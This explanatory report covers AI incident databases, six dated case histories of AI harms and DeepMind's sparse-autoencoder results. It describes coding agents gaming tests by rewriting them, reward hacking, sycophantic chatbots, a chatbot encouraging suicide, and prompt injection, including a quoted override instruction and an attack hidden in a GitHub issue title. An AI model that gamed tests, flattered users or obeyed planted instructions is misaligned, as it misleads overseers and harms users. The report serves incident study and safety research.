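Most companies that use AI build their products on models that someone else has trained. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) asked developers who build on such models which failures concerned them, and compared the answers with the AIID. They interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each and used 16 of the interviews. They recruited most of the interviewees through Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing trained models. A survey based on the interviewees' concerns then drew 86 valid responses. Two of the researchers also sorted all 874 incidents in the AIID as of January 2025 by the same concerns, sometimes placing an incident under several.

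| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Importance in survey (1–5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Problems in the model's original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Unsafe storage or transfer of data and models | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
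| Unreliable performance | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |

Developers' three highest-rated concerns in the survey were rare in the AIID, where the three lowest-rated were the most common. Gao and colleagues were especially concerned about irresponsible use, which ranked last in the survey but appeared in nearly a third of incidents. In one such case, an automated system dismissed employees without human review. About 15% of all incidents combined irresponsible use with an unreliable system.

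These results don't show that developers worry about the wrong things. The survey scores differ by only about a third of a point, so developers considered everything on the list important. Data problems also tend to be hidden from people outside the company. If a model gives biased answers because of its training data, a journalist can see the bias but usually not the data, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes data failures less visible in the AIID. The survey and the database also cover different mixes of products. Computer vision, which self-driving cars depend on, featured in 43% of the incidents but only 15% of the projects that survey respondents described.

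Developers' responses to these risks are more worrying. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 said they tested their systems for failures, but some only tried a few questions and read the answers. Only five described looking into a model's background before choosing it, and three examined the contents of the datasets. One said of choosing a model from Meta, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." Collecting complaints from users was the least common practice in the survey, and 13% of respondents never did it. This gap is serious because irresponsible use is hard to detect without hearing from users.

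Some of the obstacles were outside the developers' control. Poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied as the biggest problems in the survey. Company rules could also be too vague to follow, such as a ban on "untrusted" software libraries with no explanation of which ones were untrusted. Gao and colleagues recommend a regularly updated checklist of specific actions for each stage of development. They accept that a checklist can't replace a proper safety analysis, but many small companies and open-source projects have neither.

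These practices are self-reported. The researchers recruited five of the 16 interviewees through their own contacts and didn't test whether reading about incidents changes what developers do.

### The missing technical detail

Engineers who want to prevent a repeat need to know why a system failed, and news articles seldom explain this. Agarwal and Nene complained that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC had enough data to identify causes. Sometimes it isn't even clear whether an incident caused harm. In one incident that Li and colleagues studied, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The researchers couldn't tell whether this had been the wrong decision, so they assumed the worst, as they did whenever they were unsure if any harm had occurred.

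The AIID's editors agree that detail is often missing. Paeth and colleagues mention one entry about a Tesla that braked suddenly and another about a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. These seem to be different faults, but many crash reports contain nothing to distinguish one fault from another, so investigators group the crashes together.

The editors also argue that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. The company may not know what happened, because a customer modified the system or nobody kept the logs. It can also be impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Even a law requiring companies to report incidents would therefore leave gaps, but the editors point out that similar uncertainty hasn't stopped incident reporting in aviation and cybersecurity.

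They suggest recording the uncertainty openly. One of the AIID's classification schemes, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers what a system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong. Annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", quote the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning, so that someone with better information can correct the label. The AIID uses the scheme to generate checklists of risks for people planning similar systems. By early 2025, however, the scheme covered only 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents.

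Labelling a cause "potential" works well for researchers who want to count causes without overstating what they know. It is less useful to an engineer, because it doesn't help anyone find the bug. The editors' argument also applies better to facts that nobody knows than to facts that a company knows but won't share.

Technical detail matters less when the system worked as designed. A deepfake used for fraud may involve no malfunction, and the editors say their scheme for technical causes doesn't fit such cases. Malicious use contributed to 40% of the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues examined. For these, it would often be more useful to know how the criminal got access to the tool and whether the company had any warning.

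### What a rising count can mean

The AIID is growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026, 37% more than the 108 Atherton reported for the three months from November 2025. Some of the new entries are about old events. In September 2026, for example, the editors added a case the press had reported in 2022, in which a Kansas police lieutenant used a licence-plate reader to track his wife. The rate of new entries therefore depends partly on how quickly volunteers and editors work through old cases.

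Even with every incident filed under the right date, a count still mixes use, harm and reporting:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose that use of a system triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and each harm becomes twice as likely to be recorded. The number of recorded incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2), even though each use is safer. Total harm still rises by half (3 × 0.5), which matters to the people affected and to anyone planning services for them.

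Changes in how a database collects incidents can also look like changes in the incidents themselves. The OECD replaced its detection method in November 2024, so comparing totals across that date is risky. It also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to get more media attention. A wave of articles about product launches would lower that share without preventing any harm, so it doesn't measure safety. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the OECD monitor's entries into 14 themes, some with a growing share of coverage and others with a shrinking one. These trends are useful for studying what journalists pay attention to, but they can't show which risks are growing.

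Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three factors for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that the number of people in the United States using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it had published test results on how often its models responded badly to such conversations. The researchers applied both sets of figures to all chatbots.

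| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The database counts rose much faster than the estimated harm, and the chance of a bad response fell by almost half. These estimates are rough. The 0.15% figure comes from a single announcement in October 2025, so the estimated growth in risky conversations only reflects growth in users. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations, so the estimated number of bad responses is probably too high. After allowing for errors in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that chatbots had become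 safer per conversation while more people were exposed. They gave a 32% probability that the trend was too uncertain to classify, and a 10% probability that things were getting worse on both measures.

Better data would narrow this range. Companies would need to publish how many people use each product, what they use it for, and how often it fails in real use as well as in tests. Researchers would also need counts of harm that don't depend on the news, such as crash filings, surveys of victims or drug-safety registers. Even this would not be enough for some harms. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported.

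The share of harms recorded is the hardest of the three to measure, but epidemiologists have a method for estimating it from two independent lists. Suppose one list contains 100 cases of some harm, another contains 80, and 40 cases are on both. The second list includes 40% of the cases on the first, so it probably includes about 40% of all cases, which would make the total about 200. The AIID and the OECD monitor are poorly suited to this method because both depend largely on the same news coverage and would miss many of the same cases. Comparing either of them with records from hospitals, insurers or courts would give a better estimate.

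## Which harms were recorded first, and where: six dated case histories

Dates can show who noticed a harm first, which database counts cannot. Four dates matter for each harm: when it first appeared in a failure venue or informal post, when a main conference or journal first published a paper on it, when a major developer first acknowledged it, and when it first caused serious damage in the real world.

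Predictions don't count here, because failure venues exist to record things that happened. Posts that only retell a paper don't count either. Papers count from the day a conference or journal published them. Preprints, the drafts researchers put online before review, count for neither side, because almost every paper in the field starts as one. These are the earliest well-documented dates, but an earlier mention, even in a footnote, could still replace some of them.

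An entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in November 2020, counts as recorded on the date the editors added it, not the date of the incident.

### Reward hacking

At ICML in 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start and collected a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. They then changed the reward. At the same conference a year later, Ng, Harada and Russell proved which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best behaviour.

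OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published on 21 December 2016, describes a failure much like the bicycle case eighteen years earlier. A program learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for making progress. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. On average, it scored 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

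Clark and Amodei called this behavior "harmless and amusing" in a game. They worried that designers often can't write down exactly what they want and so reward something easier to measure. They suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people for feedback, or training on many similar games so that a program could infer what such games are usually for. They noted that the last approach could fail because a program that had played many games where leaving the road carried little penalty might assume the same somewhere it mattered.

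In August 2017 a team from DeepMind and the Australian National University used the boat example to introduce the problem at IJCAI, one of the oldest AI conferences. That November, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of small test games, some of them about reward hacking. Each game had a second score, hidden from the program, that measured what the designers really wanted.

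Two collections followed in 2018. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for stories on the mailing lists of researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection. They received 90 and published 32. In one story, from 1998, a program for landing aircraft applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, which earned the program a perfect score. Most such stories had never appeared in print. Researchers saw the incidents as bugs that had spoiled an experiment, fixed the bugs, and told the stories as jokes at conferences.

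The other collection was a spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind made in April 2018 by merging several existing lists, including one by Catherine Olsson, whose general list of AI failures McGregor had admired. It started with 30 examples, and readers later sent in 20 more through a form. Krakovna included cases where a program had satisfied the stated objective without achieving its purpose, and left out behaviour that was merely surprising. She spent about ten hours on the list in its first couple of years. She found it useful in arguments because people who hear about one loophole usually propose closing it, but find that harder to suggest after seeing 50.

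*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, presented at NeurIPS in 2022, gave a general explanation. It opens with the boat example and defines a substitute measure as safe if no change in behaviour can raise the measured score while lowering the true one. If a program may choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, a measure that differs from the true goal is safe only in the trivial case where either the measure or the goal ranks all behaviours equally. Safe substitutes do exist when the program has a limited set of behaviours to choose from.

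In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the evaluation group METR reported that leading models cheated on programming tasks. METR detected cheating in about 30% of the attempts by OpenAI's o3 at one set of research problems. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways coding agents cheat, including rewriting the tests, writing code that works only on the visible tests, and guessing what the grader will check.

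Test designers now try to prevent agents from gaming tests. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark from November, the grading program rebuilds the agent's software from source and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected answers. It gives zero if the build fails or if a group of tests runs fewer cases than declared. Because some of the official tests are public, the designers also altered them so that memorised answers would fail. The known harms up to the end of 2025 were mostly wasted work and inflated scores, with no clear case of serious harm to anyone outside.

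### Prompt injection

On 3 May 2022, Jon Cefalu of the security company Preamble privately told OpenAI that planted text could override its models' instructions. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble sent more examples the next day and then kept the finding private, as security researchers normally do while a company works on a fix.

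The attack stayed secret for about four months, until Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples on Twitter in September. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence containing an instruction to ignore its directions and output "Haha pwned!!", and it output that phrase instead of a translation. On 12 September, Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Three days later a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot built on GPT-3, and users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. Cefalu published his report on 22 September because, as he explained in a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), the attack was already in the news and people had used it in the wild.

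The attack works because developers join their own instructions to the user's text, and the model receives both as a single string. Willison compared this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, and Willison hoped the same separation would work for language models. But an OpenAI model with separate fields for instructions and input was also vulnerable, and by April 2023 Willison thought such a separation might be impossible with existing designs.

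Researchers followed with workshop papers and preprints. *Ignore previous prompt* appeared at a NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety in late 2022. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* showed that an attacker could take over an assistant without talking to it, by hiding instructions in a web page that the assistant read. The attack worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

The first prompt-injection papers at main venues seem to date from late 2023, more than a year after Willison's post. In October, the journal TMLR published the account of the Inverse Scaling Prize, which included one prompt-injection task. In December, Schulhoff and colleagues presented the results of a public hacking contest, with over 600,000 malicious prompts, at EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference. In the meantime, academics relied on informal sources. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection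 Attacks and Defenses* (2023) cites Willison's post, a security company's blog and a list of software risks alongside the workshop paper.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem publicly in March 2023, when it began connecting ChatGPT to other companies' services. Its *ChatGPT plugins* reported that testers had found that plugins without safeguards could perform "sophisticated prompt injection" and send fraudulent emails. OpenAI let its browsing tool read pages but not submit forms, which limited the damage a hijacked model could do, but the underlying weakness remained. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents through the same flaw within ten days.

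Serious harm from prompt injection took longer to appear. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* concedes that prompt injection was not a critical threat to customers in 2022, when models had little access to anything outside the conversation. What may have been the first serious case occurred on 17 February 2026. The makers of Cline, a popular coding agent, used Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming problem reports. An attacker hid an instruction in the title of one report, obtained the credentials for publishing Cline, and released a version that installed a second AI agent on users' computers. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours.

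Even this case is debatable. The second agent was harmless software, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) describes the evidence as consistent with a security researcher's demonstration. Cline found no sign that anyone had exposed user data. The AI Incident Database lists the attack as *Incident 1680*. Atherton's roundups imply that the numbering had reached only about 1618 by the end of July, so the editors probably added the case about six months after the attack.

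### Chatbots and self-harm

The first tests appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2016, when Miner and colleagues reported telling four phone assistants about suicidal thoughts and other crises. When they stated plainly that they wanted to commit suicide, only Apple's Siri and Google Now referred them to a helpline. The four assistants relied largely on scripted answers. In October 2020 the French health company Nabla described on its blog a test of GPT-3 as a medical chatbot. When a pretend patient asked whether to commit suicide, the model's answer was yes.

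On 14 March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety document for GPT-4 that an early version would produce advice or encouragement for self-harm. Two weeks later, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties, very anxious about the climate, had killed himself after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow believed he would still be alive without those conversations. The newspaper *De Standaard* then tried the same technology and found that it could encourage suicide.

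The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists the death as *Incident 505*, dated 27 March 2023, with seven press reports. The OECD's monitor also lists it, dated 30 March. Neither could have recorded it before *La Libre* did, and the monitor opened only that November. The records also repeat the newspapers' confusion about the technology. OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) attributes the chatbot to GPT-J, a freely available model, in its summary, but to ChatGPT in the explanation underneath. An engineer would need to know which system was involved, since different people built the two and could fix them.

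Lawsuits followed. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, another chatbot company, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, and the same day the company admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The Belgian man's conversations had also lasted weeks, though press reports alone couldn't show that their length was the problem. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) and a partner organisation filed seven more suits, accusing OpenAI of rushing its model GPT-4o to market without enough testing.

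State governments joined in after that:

- In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked more than a dozen companies for better safeguards. Kentucky sued Character.AI the following month, in the first chatbot-harm case by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).
- Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive on 1 June 2026. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* notes that the complaint cites Raine's death.
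- On 14 October 2026 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, places these suits after an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

OpenAI changed its product over the same period. Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company responded to the suit by pointing to a system for estimating users' ages, stricter settings for anyone whose age is uncertain, and monitoring tools for parents. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT for Teens. The order of events suggests that lawsuits did more than the 2023 records to prompt these changes, though OpenAI might have made them anyway. None of the allegations in the state suits has gone to trial.

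### Face analysis

In December 2009 two colleagues at a Texas shop posted a video of a Hewlett-Packard computer whose camera was supposed to follow the user's face. It followed one of them, a white woman, but not the other, a Black man. The company replied within days that the software relied on contrast between the eyes and the cheeks and might not work well in poor light. In 2015 Google apologised after its photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas.

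Psychologists had already studied how race affects face recognition. People recognise faces of their own race better than those of other races, and in 2002 Furl, Phillips and O'Toole reported in the journal *Cognitive Science* that some kinds of face-recognition algorithm do the same. In 2012 Klare and colleagues ran six face-recognition algorithms on police photographs and found lower accuracy for women, Black people and young adults.

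*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, appeared in February 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and used commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ to identify each person's sex. The worst error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

The video had shown one camera failing on one man, which a company could blame on the lighting. *Gender Shades* gave error rates for named products on a common set of faces, and anyone could check them. It also tested sex and skin colour together, because separate averages can hide the highest error rates. Suppose a product makes errors on 1% of light-skinned men, 7% of light-skinned women, 12% of dark-skinned men and 35% of dark-skinned women, with equal numbers in each group. Its average error rate is 6.5%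 for men and 21% for women, both well below the 35% for dark-skinned women.

The first serious harm on record came a year later, in February 2019, when police in New Jersey jailed Nijeer Parks, a Black man, for ten days after a false face-recognition match. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 includes a similar case, in which a Tennessee woman spent months in jail over a fraud in North Dakota. Any system makes some errors, so a single wrongful arrest can't prove that software treats groups unequally. Proving this takes a study with a known number of faces in each group.

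### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often invisibly, to make a model misclassify it. Researchers were clearly the first to record this harm. Biggio and colleagues presented such attacks at a European machine-learning conference in September 2013. Szegedy and colleagues, several of them at Google, followed at ICLR in April 2014. Szegedy's group worked out which tiny change to each pixel would most increase a network's error, and the altered pictures looked the same to people. Many of those pictures also fooled other networks, so an attacker didn't need access to the target network.

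Thousands of papers followed, but the failure venues have added little. An AIID record from March 2019 describes a test of Tesla's driver-assistance system by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent. They put three small stickers on a test road, and the car steered into the wrong lane. Tesla replied that the scenario was unrealistic because the driver could take over at any time.

### Sycophancy

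Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In December 2022 Ethan Perez, an organiser of the Inverse Scaling Prize, and his colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, reported a test for it in a preprint. They gave models an introduction from an imaginary user, then asked for the models' opinions. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models chose the answer that matched the user's stated views more than 90% of the time. The paper was published alongside the ACL conference in July 2023.

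In a paper presented at ICLR in 2024, Sharma and colleagues identified a likely cause of flattery in chatbots. Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Those people tended to prefer answers that agreed with them, and they sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. A model trained on these judgements will therefore learn some flattery.

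On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users posted screenshots in which the model praised absurd business plans and applauded someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two explanations, on 29 April and 2 May.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add such a test and to let behaviour problems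 block a release even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI's account closely fits Sharma's explanation, since a thumbs-up is also a judgement by someone who may enjoy being agreed with. The research already existed, and OpenAI said its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, but nobody had built a release test for it.

Courts are now considering whether sycophancy has caused serious harm. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and that ChatGPT then reinforced their delusions. The April update can't explain all the alleged cases, because Raine died two weeks before it.

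### Who was first

| Harm | Failure venue or informal post | Conference or journal | Major developer | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | December 2016: boat race | 1998: bicycle | December 2016 | No clear case by end of 2025 |
| Prompt injection | September 2022: Twitter and blog posts | October 2023 | March 2023 (told privately in May 2022) | February 2026, debatable |
| Chatbots and self-harm | October 2020: Nabla's test | March 2016: phone assistants | March 2023 | March 2023: Belgian death reported |
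| Unequal errors in face analysis | December 2009: webcam video | 2002: other-race effect | December 2009 | February 2019: false arrest |
| Adversarial examples | March 2019: Tesla test | September 2013 | April 2014 | None well documented |
| Sycophancy | April 2025: users' screenshots | July 2023 | July 2023 | April 2025, alleged |

Conventional research came first in five of the six cases. It led by 18 years for reward hacking, about seven years for face analysis, five and a half years for adversarial examples, four and a half years for self-harm, and 21 months for sycophancy. Informal posts came first only for prompt injection, by about 13 months.

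Counting from the best-known incidents and papers changes the result, with informal sources coming first in four of the six cases. The boat race came eight months before the IJCAI paper, and the webcam video came eight years before *Gender Shades*. The Belgian death was in the news for most of a year before late 2023, when De Freitas and colleagues published tests of how companion apps respond to messages about suicide.

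The two scores differ because the earliest papers were written for other readers. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted to teach a bicycle to balance, Furl and colleagues were studying human perception, and Miner and colleagues were writing for doctors. A developer could have followed AI conferences closely and missed the last two papers. The boat race did reach its audience. DeepMind (2020) retold it in a post on the same problem and warned that extra rewards can change the best behaviour unless they take a mathematical form that Ng, Harada and Russell had worked out in 1999.

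None of the six harms was first recorded in a formal failure venue, and four were on record before the AI Incident Database opened. The database did cover prompt injection before the main conferences. Its *Incident 352* describes the hijacked Twitter bot and, judging by its number, the editors probably added it within months of September 2022, about a year before the first paper at a main venue. But they were collecting other people's posts and articles, so a developer who read Willison's blog would have known sooner.

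In all four cases with a plausible serious harm, someone had recorded the problem at least 21 months earlier. The gap was 41 months for prompt injection and seven years for self-harm. Developers had time to act, so recording these harms a few months sooner would probably have made little difference.

### How far to trust the score

These six harms are all well known, and a list of well-known harms leaves out nearly all the false alarms, which makes early warnings look more reliable than they were. Suppose bloggers raise 1,000 alarms and 10 prove right, while journals raise 100 and 8 prove right. The bloggers might often be first, but only 1% of their alarms would be worth acting on, compared with 8% of the journals'.

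A fairer test would take every entry in a venue on a certain date and track what happened to each one afterwards. Krakovna's 30 examples from April 2018 would suit this well. The Inverse Scaling Prize is the closest to such a test so far, and some of its warnings no longer held when Wei and colleagues tested a larger model.

Adversarial images may be another false alarm, at least so far. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can simply knock the sign over, and attackers seem to have preferred simpler methods too. But the research was still useful because the weakness was real, even if researchers were wrong about where it would cause harm. People have since used the same methods to find strings of text that make chatbots ignore their safety training.

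The tally also depends on how one classifies the sources. The boat race can be classed as a blog post, a developer's acknowledgement or, since the AI Incident Database added it, an AI incident. The database's entry, *Incident 65*, lists OpenAI as both the developer and the alleged victim, for behaviour that OpenAI had called harmless. The prompt-injection paper at EMNLP reported on a contest, so the research came from one of the failure venues with which research is being compared. *Gender Shades* appeared at the first meeting of a conference that had grown out of a series of workshops.

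Counting preprints as research matters even more, because research then came first in all six cases. Cefalu and his colleagues put a preprint about prompt injection online in early September 2022, about a week before Goodside's posts. Willison's original post doesn't seem to have drawn on that preprint, which he listed under further reading after someone mentioned it on a discussion site. The preprint had a long technical title and described "handcrafted adversarial examples", while Goodside's version fitted in a tweet and anyone with access to GPT-3 could try it in a minute.

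Some early work went unpublished for years. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports experiments from 2022, when almost nobody had tested a defence. The researchers marked off the user's text with tags and trained GPT-3 models on examples of attacks, and this stopped most attacks. They believe these techniques influenced the defences OpenAI later built, but they posted the paper only in September 2025, so any influence must have come some other way. Developers who connected chatbots to email and web pages in 2023 did not have the paper.

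## When safety researchers reported that their own methods fell short

The team with the early prompt-injection defence took three years to post its experiments. Other safety researchers have published even disappointing results within months by writing a forum post instead of waiting for a conference. In March 2025, for example, a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models reported that a tool it had invested heavily in performed worse than a much simpler one.

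### The tool and the test

A language model turns each word it reads into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. People can't read these numbers directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates the list as a sum of a few fixed patterns from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a pattern, and each *f* measures how strongly it is present. Training minimises

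reconstruction error + λ × number of patterns in use

where λ sets how heavily to penalise extra patterns. For any one word, almost every *f* is therefore zero. Some of DeepMind's dictionaries held about 131,000 patterns. Nobody tells an SAE which patterns to find, but researchers hoped that each would match a recognisable concept. The most ambitious wanted a complete inventory of a model's concepts, so that they could check it for anything dangerous. In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind team had named scaling up SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals.

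It is hard to tell how well an SAE works because nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare it with. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tried SAEs on a practical task, detecting users who wanted a chatbot to help them do harm. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples and flags a prompt if the weighted sum is high.

The team expected the probe to outperform SAEs on prompts like those in its training data, but thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar ones. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental patterns in the data, while a detector limited to a few readable concepts should be less likely to do so. To test this, the researchers added jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They made other dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for instance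 by asking only how many words a request contained. The final test had 3,850 prompts, with jailbreaks and harmless framings that were not in the detectors' training data.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and at least 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. No single SAE pattern could properly separate the training examples. A detector using about 20 patterns did very well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

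Part of the problem was that SAEs lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's approximation of the activations, the probe's score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in an early version of the test. The team noticed it when a pattern for question marks turned out to be one of the best detectors. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs because fixing the flaw also helped the linear probe, which would otherwise have learned the same shortcut.

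### The decision and the objections

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. They said this one test alone would not have changed their plans. But other researchers had found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and for steering their behaviour, and most of the successes were on narrow or contrived tasks.

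They also relied on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared SAEs with simpler detectors on a wide range of datasets, including hard cases with little data or wrong labels. SAEs did not consistently outperform the simpler detectors. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers admitted that promising results had repeatedly misled them until they tried harder to find a strong baseline. The paper isn't fully independent support, however, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects.

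Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that the DeepMind test could not show much about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe on new prompts, because expecting it to win also meant assuming that detectors generalise better when they use only a few concepts. He thought that losing to a simple classifier should usually count against interpretability research in general, since it means the task didn't require understanding the model. Smith and colleagues had partly conceded his point about SAEs in their report, saying they were no longer sure that an ideal SAE should have won.

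Nanda replied that several failures combined had changed his mind. He could have accepted a slightly worse score, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concept. Arthur Conmy, another member of the team, also thought SAEs had delivered too little for the effort the field had put into them.

Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company, defended methods that learn without labels, arguing that only they can discover something new. A probe for deception needs examples of deception, so somebody has to suspect the problem first. Nanda agreed that most of the good uses of SAEs were in discovery. He leaned towards making discovery the field's central focus, though he saw good arguments either way.

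A commenter on the forum objected that a model might have its own concept of harmful intent, close but not identical to the one in the dataset. An SAE that correctly identified the model's concept would then score lower because that concept differed from the dataset's. The commenter suggested a fairer test, which was to use SAEs to predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse a request.

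Marks wanted tests in which labelled data is hard to get. In one of his own experiments, a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely partly on gender. Marks and his colleagues used an SAE to find the patterns that responded to gender and switched them off, without using examples that isolated gender. But deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, and Marks said this made him less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder problems.

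### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

Later evidence on the original hope for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is mostly negative. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial problem where they knew all the true features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. By then, Google DeepMind's team had moved further away from SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks.

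Some researchers now doubt that what a model's neurons represent needs separating. The usual argument for SAEs was that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, which people must separate before they can interpret the model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its most famous examples of such neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative responses are counted separately. The figure depends on the cutoff for weak responses and on what qualifies as one job.

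A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text, much as DeepMind had used SAE patterns. This newer method generally beat keyword searches but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Much the same kind of classifier had outperformed SAEs in DeepMind's report twenty months earlier.

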